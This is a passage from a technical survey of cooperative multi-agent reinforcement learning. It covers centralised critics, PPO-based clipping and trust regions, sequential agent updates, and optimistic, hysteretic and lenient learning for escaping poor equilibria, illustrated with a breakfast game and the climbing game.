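The cancellation can fail for particular actions. If the controlled pair chooses 0 only 20% of the time, its usual choice does better with the second team, while 0 does better with the first. The baseline then moves in the wrong direction for 0, and the variance of that action's advantage rises from 0.221 to 0.265. McAlinden and colleagues conjecture that the variance still falls on average over all the actions a policy takes. This must be true for complete returns and an exact critic, because the average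 return given more information predicts the return at least as well as the average given less. In the example, the overall variance falls from 0.151 to 0.147.

The experiments used two existing algorithms, POAM and MAT. In Stag Hunt, a grid game where capturing the most valuable prey takes two agents, teams trained with the better-informed critic learned faster. With MAT, they also earned more reward alongside all four types of unfamiliar teammate, and the difference was significant for three. In a StarCraft battle of eight marines against nine, the critic helped POAM with all five types of teammate, but the differences for MAT were not significant. The significance tests treat every pairing of a trained team with a set of teammates as a separate data point, but many pairings share a team, so the reported p-values are probably too small.

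### Critics for teams of language models

For a language model, the history is a long text and the action is a whole message. Liu, Chen and colleagues applied a centralised critic to this setting in *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* (2026). Each model writes using only its own history, but during training a critic reads all the models' histories and estimates the team's future reward. The advantage is the change in that estimate plus any immediate reward. Every model's message in that turn receives the same advantage, so the method does not separate their contributions.

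Chen, Liu and Amato (2026), in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, argue that it is hard for a critic to extract the relevant facts from such long texts. Their method, BCMAAC, gives each agent a small recurrent network that turns structured information, such as the resources the agent has seen and the messages it has received, into a list of numbers called a belief. Each agent's language model uses that agent's belief when writing, and the critic receives all the agents' beliefs instead of the texts.

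Two extra training tasks shape the beliefs: predicting the partner's action and predicting hidden facts about the task. The correct answers come from finished episodes and the simulator's internal records, and the agents need them only during training.

The table gives percentage success on six two-agent tasks. For the two web-search tasks, it gives a score for how well the answer matched the correct one.

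| Task | One trained agent | Critic reads full texts | BCMAAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft, gathering resources | 70.1 | 78.4 | 92.8 |
| Minecraft, building a bridge | 30.1 | 80.6 | 94.4 |
| Web search across languages | 51.9 | 45.1 | 53.2 |
| Web search across sources | 19.7 | 47.6 | 58.5 |
| Phone assistant | 55.8 | 59.2 | 77.5 |
| Editing a file system | 66.9 | 58.9 | 73.0 |

With the full-text critic, the pair did worse than a single agent on two tasks. One was the file-system task, where one agent can only read and the other can only write, so splitting the work adds a handover at every step. BCMAAC scored highest on all six tasks. On the phone-assistant task, predicting only the partner's action gave 64.5% and predicting only hidden facts gave 70.4%, so both predictions seem to contribute.

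These scores do not show how much of the improvement comes from the critic, because BCMAAC also gives the beliefs to the actors. Testing a version that gives beliefs only to the critic would separate the two effects. The test sets are also small, with 3 to 30 tasks each, and the bridge result comes from three maps.

Replacing the texts with beliefs brings back the risk from Dec-Tiger. If a belief leaves out something that affects what the agents will do next, the critic gives the same value to situations whose values should differ. Chen and colleagues prove that nothing is lost if the beliefs contain everything relevant to future reward, but training does not guarantee this.

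### Which critic to start with

If a simulator can record everything, a critic that sees all the histories and the true state is the safest first choice. If there are also records of teammates outside the program's control, their histories belong in the critic's input too. Decentralised critics are the better first choice if the agents' data cannot be pooled, or if the team is large and its members rarely affect each other.

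A critic that sees only the true state is reasonable when agents without memory perform as well as agents with it. Two short training runs, one with memory and one without, are enough to check this. If results with a centralised critic vary widely between seeds, the easiest remedy is to use larger batches. When each agent has only a few actions, averaging an action-value critic's estimates over the other agents' actions also removes some of this noise, without more data.

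## Controlling how fast and in what order the agents change

Fingerprints and centralised critics help a learner cope with changes in its partners, but they don't slow those changes. An independent learner can adapt to its partners if they change slowly relative to how fast it learns, so limiting the size of every agent's updates reduces non-stationarity. Each agent can apply this limit without data from the others.

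### PPO's clipped update

PPO collects a batch of episodes, takes several gradient steps on it and then discards it. After the first step, the policy no longer matches the one that produced the batch. PPO corrects for this with the ratio $\rho = \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid h)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid h)$, an importance weight for the agent's own policy. For each sample, the actor maximises

$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big)$$

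Here $\hat A$ is the estimated advantage, and the clip function moves any ratio outside the range to the nearest end. The symbol $\epsilon$ now stands for the clip range, often 0.2, not an exploration rate.

When both breakfast agents choose at random, cereal has an advantage of +0.5 for agent 1. Raising its probability from 0.5 to 0.6 brings the ratio to 1.2. Beyond that point the objective stops growing, so cereal samples contribute no gradient. Pickles have an advantage of −0.5, and their samples stop contributing once their probability falls to 0.4, which is when cereal's reaches 0.6. The minimum in the formula matters if a step goes the wrong way. If cereal's probability drops to 0.3, the unclipped term is the smaller one, so its gradient still applies and raises the probability.

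For agent 2, this update raises the value of milk from 1.5 to 1.8. Without the limit, many gradient steps on the same batch could make agent 1 serve cereal almost always, and so raise milk's value close to 3, before agent 2 had any new data.

### Independent PPO

Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, tested independent PPO on 16 small battles in StarCraft II. They trained each agent with its own clipped update and a critic that used only local observations. Independent PPO beat QMIX, which uses the true state during training, on three of the difficult maps and was competitive on several others.

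This surprised people because independent learners have no convergence guarantee, and independent critics had performed clearly worse than centralised ones in the COMA experiments. Researchers had also put most of their effort into using central information better.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that removing all clipping gave poor results on all six maps tested, and that clipping the policy was essential. They also tested whether clipping helps only by slowing learning, but lowering the learning rate of an unclipped actor-critic did not bring the same improvement. They suggest that clipping, unlike a lower learning rate, blocks occasional catastrophic updates.

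The ablation shows that clipping mattered in this program, but the settings make it harder to explain why. On the map called corridor, each batch seems to have allowed only two gradient steps. The ratio is exactly 1 before the first step, so clipping can affect only the second.

The agents were only partly independent, because they shared one actor network and one critic network, which pooled their experience. The results are therefore not evidence that separately owned agents would do as well. Independent PPO also fell into a shadowed equilibrium in a hunting game with a penalty for failed coordination, so StarCraft may not have such an equilibrium.

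### MAPPO and the settings that mattered

MAPPO keeps the same clipped actors but gives the value function central information. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) compares MAPPO with independent PPO and QMIX on 23 StarCraft maps. The table shows median win rates (%) over six seeds on five of the hardest maps.

| Map | Independent PPO | MAPPO | QMIX |
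|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 98 | 100 | 84 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 84 | 88 | 9 |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 and 6 | 83 | 84 | 83 |
| MMM2 | 87 | 91 | 88 |
| 27 marines against 30 | 70 | 94 | 39 |

The central value function made a clear difference only with 27 marines. Some of the other results had standard deviations above 30 points across seeds. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues had listed MAPPO at 0% on corridor, using another group's figures, and independent PPO at 80%. Since a tuned MAPPO later reached 100%, the earlier failure must have come from the implementation or its settings.

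Much of the improvement came from taking fewer gradient steps on each batch. Single-agent programs commonly split a batch into 32 or 64 mini-batches and make tens of passes over it. Ten passes over 32 mini-batches make 320 gradient steps. On difficult tasks, Yu and colleagues recommend five to ten passes over the whole batch, or five to ten steps. In their StarCraft tests, MAPPO consistently learned worse policies with 15 passes. With four mini-batches, it failed on every map they selected, while a single batch was best on 22 of 23.

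They also advise keeping the clip range below 0.2. A range of 0.05 slowed learning on several maps, but final performance was consistently high and varied less. To improve the estimates, they recommend rescaling the value function's targets by their running mean and standard deviation, and using a batch above a critical size that depends on the task.

Yu and colleagues suggest that fewer passes over each batch and tighter clipping help because they limit non-stationarity. The results fit this explanation, but reusing a batch too often can also make a single agent overfit to it, and splitting a batch makes each gradient noisier. Repeating the test with the other agents' policies frozen would separate these causes.

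### Why a limit on each agent is not a limit on the team

When agents choose independently, the ratio of a joint action's new probability to its old one is the product of the agents' individual ratios. If every agent makes its part of a joint action 1.2 times as likely, the joint action becomes 1.44 times as likely with two agents, 2.49 with five and 6.19 with ten. To keep the joint ratio from exceeding 1.2 with ten agents, each agent's ratio would have to stay below about 1.018.

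Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, analysed this problem. A trust region is a limit on how far a policy may move in one update. The usual single-agent proof that small updates improve the return assumes a fixed environment. It carries over to a team if the program clips the joint ratio, but not if it clips each agent's ratio separately, as independent PPO and MAPPO do. Sun and colleagues showed that the change in one agent's environment splits into a sum of parts, one for each agent's update. They therefore limit the total:

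$$\alpha = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi_j, \tilde\pi_j)\big] \le \delta$$

The total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Raising the probability of cereal from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a distance of 0.1. Splitting a total allowance of $\delta$ evenly among $N$ agents gives each one $\delta/N$. If $\delta = 0.5$, each agent gets 0.1 in a team of five and 0.05 in a team of ten, so the clip range should shrink as the team grows.

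The paper also presents a theorem as a guarantee that each update improves the return, but the theorem is too weak for that. Its lower limit on the improvement is an estimated gain minus a penalty of $2N\gamma\xi\alpha/(1-\gamma)$, all divided by $1-\gamma$, where $\xi$ is an upper limit on the size of any advantage. The estimated gain cannot exceed $2\xi\alpha$. With ten agents and $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty is 990 times that maximum, so the lower limit is negative for every update, however small. In the single-agent theorem, the penalty shrinks with the square of the update's size, so a small enough step in a good direction is guaranteed to improve the return. The case for smaller clip ranges in larger teams therefore rests on the arithmetic of joint ratios and on experiments.

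The experiments support this. In StarCraft, the summed distance grew almost in proportion to the number of agents when the clip range was fixed at 0.1. That range gave the best returns on the four maps shown, while training with ranges of 0.5 and 1.0 soon got stuck, especially with 10 or 27 marines. For those two teams, Sun and colleagues prefer still smaller values, from 0.03 to 0.08. With a range of 0.01, teams of five and eight improved too slowly.

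They also found that clipping the joint ratio worked better than clipping each agent's ratio with the same setting. This comparison is uneven because a joint clip of 0.1 aims to keep the joint ratio below 1.1, while 27 separate clips of 0.1 allow it to reach 13.

Clipping does not strictly enforce any of these limits. Ratios in the StarCraft runs rose above 1.2 with a clip range of 0.1, and up to 1.6 with a range of 0.3. The breakfast game shows one way this can happen. Suppose agent 1 always serves cereal, agent 2 pours milk 10% of the time and vodka otherwise, and the clip range is 0.2. The milk samples stop contributing gradient when milk's probability reaches 0.12. But the vodka samples have a negative advantage, so they keep lowering vodka's probability until it has fallen from 0.9 to 0.72. This raises milk's probability to 0.28, a ratio of 2.8. Anyone relying on a trust region should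 log the actual distance between the old and new policies and stop using a batch when it gets too large.

### When two improvements cancel

Suppose the breakfast agents have settled on pickles with milk, which earns 0. Agent 1 could earn 3 by switching to cereal if Agent 2 kept serving milk. Agent 2 could earn 1 by switching to vodka if Agent 1 kept serving pickles. If both switch at once, they serve cereal with vodka and still earn 0. Each then has a reason to switch back, and they can keep switching back and forth for ever.

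Small steps avoid the problem here. If each agent shifts its probabilities by 0.1 at a time, the average reward rises from 0 to 0.36 after one step and to 0.64 after two. After three, agent 1 serves cereal 30% of the time, which is above the 25% at which milk becomes the better drink. Agent 2 therefore starts shifting back towards milk, and the pair moves towards the best breakfast.

Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which a trust region is too large to prevent the clash. Two agents draw numbers from bell curves centred on −0.25 and 0.25, and the reward is the product of the two numbers. The trust region lets each agent move its centre by up to 1. If both move at once, they reach 0.75 and −0.75, and the expected reward falls from −0.06 to −0.56. If agent 1 moves to 0.75 first, agent 2 responds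 by moving to 1.25, and the expected reward rises to 0.94. Kuba, Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to the joint direction of the update, but moving in that direction raises the expected reward at first. It falls below its starting value only if each agent moves by more than 0.5.

Simultaneous updates can diverge when each agent switches to its exact best response to the others' current policies. *Dealing With Non-stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three agents each take a noisy reading of the same quantity and multiply it by a number of their choice. The team's estimate is the average of the three results. Starting from 0, each agent's best multiplier is 2, because it assumes the other two will contribute nothing. Together they overshoot, so all three change to −0.67,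 then to 2.89, and the swings keep growing. If they update one at a time instead, their multipliers after the first round are 2, 0.67 and 0.22, and all three converge to 0.86 over later rounds.

If the agents update in turn and each finds its true best response, the team's return never falls, because an agent can always keep its current policy. The return therefore converges, but the outcome may be poor. Starting from pickles with milk, the team ends with a return of 3 if agent 1 updates first. If agent 2 updates first, the team ends with pickles and vodka, a return of 1, which neither agent can improve by changing its policy alone.

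### Sequential updates from one batch

The simplest way to update agents in turn is to collect new episodes after each agent's update. With ten agents, each round of updates then takes ten batches of episodes instead of one. Kuba and colleagues found a way to update all the agents in turn from one batch.

Their method uses an identity called the advantage decomposition. For any order of the agents, the joint advantage is a sum in which each agent's term compares its action with its average behaviour, given the actions of the agents before it:

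$$A(s, a_1, \dots, a_n) = \sum_{m=1}^{n} \big[\,Q(s, a_1, \dots, a_m) - Q(s, a_1, \dots, a_{m-1})\,\big]$$

When $Q$ omits some agents' actions, it averages over those agents' policies. If both agents' policies are random, cereal has an average value of 1.5 against an overall average of 1, so agent 1's term is 0.5. Once the cereal is fixed, milk raises the value from 1.5 to 3, so agent 2's term is 1.5. The two terms add up to 2, which is the joint advantage of cereal with milk. COMA's credits for the same breakfast add up to 3. The decomposition holds in every cooperative Markov game because the intermediate terms cancel, and it does not depend on any assumption about how the reward splits between agents.

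When agent $m$'s turn comes, the agents before it already have new policies. The program multiplies each sample's joint advantage by those agents' new-to-old policy ratios and uses the result in agent $m$'s update. All the agents can use the same advantage estimates.

This correction can reverse an agent's choice. Suppose agent 1 serves cereal 22% of the time and pickles otherwise, while agent 2 serves milk or vodka with equal probability. Milk is worth 0.66 to agent 2 and vodka 0.78, so a simultaneous update would move agent 2 towards vodka. Suppose instead that agent 1 updates first and raises cereal to 26.4%. The cereal samples now have a weight of 1.2 and the pickles samples 0.94. After reweighting, milk is worth 0.79 and vodka 0.74, so agent 2 moves towards milk.

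Kuba and colleagues built two algorithms on this scheme. Heterogeneous-agent trust region policy optimisation (HATRPO) limits the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each agent's old and new policies. HAPPO uses PPO's clipping instead and takes less computation.

### What monotonic improvement guarantees

The proof covers an idealised version in which the agents take turns, each maximising its term of the decomposition minus a penalty for changing its policy. An agent can always score zero by keeping its current policy, so its best choice never scores below zero, and the team's return never falls. If every order of agents has some chance of occurring, the policies also approach Nash equilibria. Pickles with vodka is a Nash equilibrium, so a team can stay there for ever under this guarantee.

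The idealised version also needs exact advantages and agents that see the true state. Its penalty is the largest divergence in any state multiplied by $4\gamma \max|A|/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that factor is 39,600 times the largest advantage, which would make the updates tiny. HATRPO and HAPPO replace the penalty with looser limits. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a fuller account of the theory, calls them "tractable approximations" of the idealised version. With either one, an update can still make the team worse.

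### Results and costs of sequential updates

HATRPO, HAPPO and MAPPO all won 100% of their battles on three StarCraft maps, so those tests did not show which method was better. Kuba and colleagues found larger differences in simulated robots whose limbs or joints are separate agents. HATRPO and HAPPO did better than independent PPO, MAPPO and MADDPG in every scenario shown, and HATRPO's lead grew with the number of agents. In two further tests, updating the agents in a fixed order instead of a random one lowered HATRPO's final performance, especially with six agents.

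The PPO baselines in the main comparison shared one policy network among agents with different jobs, which can be a serious handicap. If half of ten agents must choose 0 and the other half 1, identical random policies succeed at most 0.2% of the time. Kuba and colleagues report that HATRPO also beat baselines with separate networks, so sharing does not explain HATRPO's whole advantage. A shared network can also avoid the problem if it receives each agent's identity as an input.

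HAPPO did less well in a comparison by Wang, Tian and colleagues in *Order Matters* (2023). They point out that HAPPO's theory covers the team's whole round of updates, not each agent's step, so one agent's update can undo some of the progress from earlier updates. Their method, A2PO, also corrects for how earlier agents' updates change what happens later in the episode. The table shows median win rates (%) in StarCraft.

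| Map | MAPPO | HAPPO | A2PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 marines against 9 | 84 | 97 | 100 |
| MMM2 | 91 | 52 | 98 |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 and 6 | 83 | 38 | 94 |
| Mean of nine maps | 89 | 82 | 97 |

All the agents shared a network in these runs, which goes against HAPPO's design because updating "agent 1" also changes every other agent. The low scores are evidence against combining HAPPO with a shared network, but weaker evidence about how it performs with separate networks.

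A2PO also chooses the order in which agents update, alternating between the agent with the largest expected absolute advantage and a random one. If the breakfast agents mostly serve pickles with milk but explore a little, agent 1 has more to gain, so a rule like this would update it first and lead the pair to cereal. In tests by Wang and colleagues, this mixed rule did better than a fixed order. A2PO also gives earlier agents a narrower clip range, because their changes affect every agent that updates after them.

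Sequential updates take longer because the agents cannot train in parallel. For tasks with many agents, Wang and colleagues updated the agents in blocks to keep the training time comparable with other methods. The sample weights also vary more for agents updated later. If each agent's ratio can reach 1.2, the first nine agents can multiply the weights of the tenth agent's samples by up to 5.2. Updating the agents in random order at least prevents the same agent from always getting the noisiest data.

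### Different learning rates for different agents

Nekoei and colleagues proposed a compromise between updating all agents at once and updating them in turn. One agent learns at a fast rate while the others learn slowly, and after a set number of steps another agent becomes the fast one. Setting the rates equal gives ordinary independent learning, and setting the slow rate to zero gives sequential learning. The agents must agree on the schedule beforehand but need not share observations or actions, so the method suits teams that cannot train centrally.

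Nekoei and colleagues added the scheme to independent Q-learning and independent PPO and tested both on 12 tasks, with returns rescaled to between 0 and 1. The mean return rose from 0.363 to 0.404 for Q-learning and from 0.534 to 0.599 for PPO. Part of this gain may come from tuning. The new versions had two learning rates and a switching period to choose, and the paper reports the best combination for each task, which gives them more chances of a lucky result. When they allowed both versions of Q-learning the same 50 tuning trials, the new version did better on seven of ten tasks.

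Different learning speeds can also change which outcome a team reaches. If the breakfast agents start at pickles with milk and follow the gradient of the reward in very small steps, they reach cereal with milk even at equal rates. They end at pickles with vodka only if agent 2 learns more than nine times as fast as agent 1. Rotating the fast role reduces the risk of such a lasting imbalance, but only if the roles switch soon enough. The published pseudocode has an error in the line that picks the next fast agent, so with two agents the fast role never switches.

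In Duan and colleagues' method, RELED, a language model writes examples for the agents to imitate, and the agents take turns only when producing those examples. RELED randomly divides the agents into groups, and one group at a time follows the language model's instructions while the others keep their current policies. Each agent still trains independently on its own experience and the examples, so the agents do not take turns updating their policies.

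### When the agents also act in turn

Random update orders suit agents that act at the same time. *SeeUPO* (2026) trains language-model agents that act one after another, and updates them in reverse, starting with the last to act. It compares this with the natural order and a random order, using Qwen-3 models on two benchmarks for tool-using agents. It argues that random orders fail when agents act in sequence.

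In the breakfast game, the update order matters if agent 2 sees the food before pouring. Suppose agent 2 pours vodka whatever the food. If agent 1 updates first, it settles on pickles. Agent 2 then has no reason to change its response to pickles, and it gets no data on cereal unless agent 1 explores. If agent 2 updates first and its data include both foods, it learns to pour milk with cereal and vodka with pickles. Agent 1 then finds that cereal earns 3 and pickles 1, and chooses cereal. Updating the agents in the reverse of the order in which they act works because each agent learns against later agents that have already learned how to respond. It still needs data on the choices that earlier agents currently avoid.

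## Getting a team out of a poor joint habit

Once the breakfast agents have settled on pickles with vodka, neither can do better by changing its choice alone. The size and order of the agents' updates can affect which breakfast they settle on, but not whether they leave it afterwards. To reach cereal and milk, each agent needs to give less weight to failures that happen because its partner isn't yet choosing the matching item.

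### The climbing game

The standard test of this problem is the climbing game, or Climb game, which Claus and Boutilier used in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998). Two agents each choose *a*, *b* or *c* and receive the same reward. The last column gives agent 1's average reward against a partner that chooses at random.

| Agent 1's action | Agent 2: *a* | Agent 2: *b* | Agent 2: *c* | Average |
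|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 11 | −30 | 0 | −19/3 ≈ −6.3 |
| *b* | −30 | 7 | 0 | −23/3 ≈ −7.7 |
| *c* | 0 | 6 | 5 | 11/3 ≈ 3.7 |

Agent 2's averages for the same actions are −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. Both agents therefore start by moving towards *c*, although choosing *a* together gives a reward of 11. Action *a* becomes agent 1's best choice only when agent 2 chooses *a* more than about 65% of the time, assuming agent 2 divides its other choices evenly between *b* and *c*.

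Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2018), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, formally define a shadowed equilibrium. A worse joint action shadows a better one if an agent that deviates alone from the better one can earn less than it could by any lone deviation from the worse one. In the climbing game, an agent that deviates alone when both play *a* can drop from 11 to −30, while one that deviates alone when both play *c* never gets less than 0. The breakfast game has no shadowed equilibrium, since every lone deviation earns 0. Its agents get stuck only if they start out near pickles and vodka, whereas in the climbing game even agents that start by acting at random move away from the best joint action.

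### Why a centralised critic does not help

A centralised critic can learn that *a* with *a* gives a reward of 11, but by the equal-gradient theorem this does not change agent 1's average update. When agent 1 chooses *a*, the critic returns 11, −30 or 0, depending on agent 2's action, and against a random partner these values still average −19/3. A controller that chooses both actions together directly selects the pair with the reward of 11.

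In *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, agents failed to settle on the payoff of 11 whether their critics were centralised or decentralised. In the paper's Move Box task, agents with either kind of critic also settled for the near target, worth 10, instead of the far one, worth 100.

The paper explains Move Box as another shadowed equilibrium, but exploration is probably as much of a problem as shadowing. The payoffs alone do not produce a shadowed equilibrium. If each agent picked a target once, the far target would be the better choice whenever the partner's chance of picking it was above one in eleven. But reaching the far target takes more joint moves, so agents that still act largely at random seldom get there.

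### Where the learners end up

Both that paper and its extended version, *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report that the learners in the climbing game converge to *c* with *c*. That pair is not an equilibrium. If agent 1 keeps choosing *c*, agent 2 can raise the reward from 5 to 6 by switching to *b*. Agent 1 can then raise it to 7 by switching to *b* as well. At *b* with *b*, neither agent can gain by switching alone, so the agents stop there, even though *a* with *a* is also an equilibrium and gives a reward of 11.

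The figure plots the mean return and its spread over 50 runs of each method. It supports the claim that agents trained with either kind of critic do not reach the return of 11. It is weaker evidence about where learning stops, because even if the return stays at 5, agent 2 could still be learning about *b*, but extremely slowly because it almost never tries it. Palmer and colleagues expect agents that keep exploring a little to climb from *c* to *b*, and some of their own learners did.

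The choice of remedy depends on this distinction. A pair playing *c* with *c* can improve through ordinary learning if it explores more, but when both play *b*, an agent that tries *a* alone loses 30.

### Ignoring disappointing results

Lauer and Riedmiller proposed the simplest remedy in 2000. In their distributed Q-learning, an agent raises its estimate when a result is better than expected and otherwise leaves it alone:

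$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \max\big(Q(s,a),\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big)$$

If the estimates start low enough, each one rises to the best result its action has produced. Agent 1's estimates rise to 11 for *a*, 7 for *b* and 6 for *c*. Because the reward is shared, both agents receive 11 the first time they both choose *a*, and they switch to *a* in the same episode.

A second rule deals with ties. In the two-agent penalty game, *a* with *a* and *c* with *c* both give a reward of 10, so an agent cannot choose between *a* and *c* from its estimates alone. Lauer and Riedmiller's agents switch actions only when another action has a strictly higher estimate, so both stay with whichever pair first earned 10. Omidshafiei and colleagues describe the algorithm as optimal for deterministic tasks.

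Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat introduced in 2007, is less extreme. It uses the normal learning rate $\alpha$ when the temporal-difference error $\delta$ is positive and a smaller rate $\beta$ when it is negative:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \begin{cases} \alpha\,\delta & \text{if } \delta > 0 \\ \beta\,\delta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A ratio $\beta/\alpha$ of 1 gives ordinary Q-learning, and a ratio of 0 gives the optimistic rule. With a ratio of 0.1 and a random partner, agent 1's estimate for *a* settles around the value at which upward and downward moves balance:

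$$(11 - Q) + 0.1\,(0 - Q) + 0.1\,(-30 - Q) = 0$$

This gives $Q$ = 8/1.2 ≈ 6.7. The same calculation gives 3.3 for *b* and 5.4 for *c*, so the best action now has the highest value. The same is true for agent 2, whose values are 6.7, 4.8 and 4.2. This works only if the ratio is below 1/7. At 0.2, agent 1 would still prefer *c*.

Hysteretic learning is better at preventing a poor habit than at breaking one. Suppose the pair has already settled on *b* and each agent chooses at random in 10% of games. When agent 1 tries *a*, its partner nearly always plays *b*, so with a ratio of 0.1 agent 1's estimate is about −15 for *a*, against 6.8 for *b*. The ratio would have to fall below about 0.004 for agent 1 to prefer *a*. A poor habit is easier to break in the breakfast game, which has no penalty. Ordinarily, agent 1 prefers cereal only if its partner pours milk in more than 25% of games. A ratio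 of 0.1 lowers that threshold to about 5%, which is roughly how often a partner that has settled on vodka pours milk when it explores in 10% of games.

### When rewards are random

Optimistic learning attributes a low reward to the partner's action. Palmer and colleagues use a version of the climbing game in which *b* with *b* gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average reward is still 7, so *a* with *a* is still the best outcome. The table shows agent 1's estimates against a random partner.

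| Rule | *a* | *b*, fixed rewards | *b*, random rewards | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | −6.3 | −7.7 | −7.7 | 3.7 |
| Hysteretic, ratio 0.1 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| Fully optimistic | 11 | 7 | 14 | 6 |

The optimistic agents choose *b* because their estimate of its value keeps the reward of 14 and ignores the zeros. They never revise that estimate, even though *b* yields only 7 on average. Hysteretic agents rank *a* first at the start, but if both drift to *b*, their estimate for *b* rises to about 12.7, above the maximum reward of 11 from *a*.

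Lenient learning makes the optimism temporary. Each pair of observation and action has a temperature $\tau$, which falls every time the agent encounters that pair. The agent ignores a disappointing result with probability

$$l = 1 - e^{-K\tau}$$

where $K$ is a constant. On average, ignoring a share $l$ of the bad results has the same effect as a hysteretic ratio of $1 - l$. With $K = 1$, a temperature of 2.3 corresponds to a ratio of 0.1, and the ratio approaches 1 as the temperature approaches 0. By then the agent is averaging its results, so it finds out that the random version of *b* is worth only 7.

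Temporary optimism can be enough because two agents that already choose *a* have reason to keep choosing it without optimism. Once both choose *a* and explore in 10% of games, the ordinary average is 9.3 for *a* and 0.4 for *c*. But against a random partner, *a* keeps its lead only until the temperature falls to about 1.9, so the partner must shift towards *a* before then.

### Deep versions

Omidshafiei and colleagues applied hysteretic learning to recurrent Q-networks in their method that also uses concurrent replay. They chose it over full optimism because an agent that ignores every low return badly overestimates values in a random environment. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) applied leniency to deep Q-networks. Its agents store the leniency value with each step in the replay buffer, so an agent that replays an early step still treats it as leniently as when it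 was stored.

Hysteretic networks delay learning from bad results by different amounts in different situations, so their estimates can lose their optimism at different times. This weakness does not show up in a single-decision game. *Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) addresses it by having the network estimate how likely each new result is. The method multiplies each negative update by that likelihood or by $\beta$, whichever is larger. As predictions improve, likelihoods rise and the optimism fades. Results that stay unpredictable, such as those of a partner that keeps changing, continue to get a low learning rate.

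Palmer and colleagues tested the two approaches in a longer version of the climbing game, in which two firefighters on a grid each pick up one item and then meet at a fire. The best choice is two explosive devices, which corresponds to both agents playing *a* in the climbing game. Combining an explosive with an extinguisher brings a penalty, and a fire blanket is safe but less effective. With fixed rewards, lenient agents and hysteretic agents with a ratio of 0.5 learned not to settle for the blanket, but hysteretic agents with a ratio of 0.9 came to favour it. A ratio as high as 0.5 was probably enough because the penalty was mild, at −1 against a best reward of 0.8.

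Results were worse when two extinguishers gave a reward of 1 in 60% of episodes and 0 in the rest. Hysteretic agents then chose extinguishers more often, although explosives gave a higher average reward. Lenient agents resisted this better, but struggled once randomly moving civilians blocked their paths. Fast temperature cooling left them vulnerable to long spells of poor coordination, and with slow cooling they had still not converged after 10,000 episodes.

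Letting the agents see each other pick up equipment often helped. With ratios of 0.7 and 0.9, hysteretic agents reached the best policy in many runs when they could see each other, but in only two when they could not. An agent that sees its partner take an explosive can take one without risk. Making commitments visible, where a designer can do so, may be easier than tuning a learning rate.

Palmer and colleagues' own method, NUI-DDQN, is designed to separate bad luck from bad coordination. For each item, an agent keeps a range of total rewards that it treats as coordinated. The range starts at the highest reward seen and slowly extends downwards, but only after episodes that come close to that highest reward. The agent discards episodes that fall below the range. Ideally, the range for extinguishers extends to 0 but not to −1, so the agent keeps the unlucky episodes that score 0, discards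 the disasters that score −1, and values extinguishers at about 0.6. It then prefers explosives, which it values at 0.8. In every setting, the method mostly found the best policy. However, it requires a label for the item involved in each episode, and it depends on disasters giving a lower reward than a coordinated pair gets with the worst luck.

### Aiming the actor at the best equilibrium

A centralised critic makes the separation easier, because it sees what the partner did. Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use one to train each actor as if its partners would always choose the actions that suit it best. The advantage of agent $i$'s action becomes

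$$\max_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}} Q(s, a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}) - V(s)$$

In the climbing game the first term is 11, 7 or 6, whatever agent 2 is doing. In the breakfast game it is 3 for cereal and 1 for pickles. With this change of target, the method no longer follows the gradient of the team's current return, so the equal-gradient theorem does not apply to it.

The values match those of Lauer and Riedmiller's rule, but the optimism applies only to the partners' choices. The critic averages over random rewards, so it should value *b* with *b* at 7 in the version that pays 14 or 0. Christianos and colleagues did not test that version.

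The method assumes a no-conflict game, in which every agent has the same favourite outcomes. Shared rewards guarantee this, but some games with separate rewards also qualify, such as the stag hunt. Two hunters earn 4 each if both go for the stag and 2 each if both make the safe choice of leaving it. If only one goes for the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 3. With a partner who chooses at random, going for the stag earns 2 on average and the safe choice earns 2.5. With a partner who always picks the response that is best for the hunter, the stag earns 4 and the safe choice earns 3.

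Over five seeds, Pareto Actor-Critic was the only one of nine methods to find a best equilibrium in all three matrix games: the climbing game with two agents, the same game with three, and a penalty game. MAPPO failed to find the best equilibrium in either climbing game. Friends-QL, a Q-learning method that makes the same assumption about partners, solved both climbing games but failed the penalty game. The penalty game has two best outcomes, *a* with *c* and *c* with *a*, and Friends-QL's agents sometimes aimed at different ones and lost 100.

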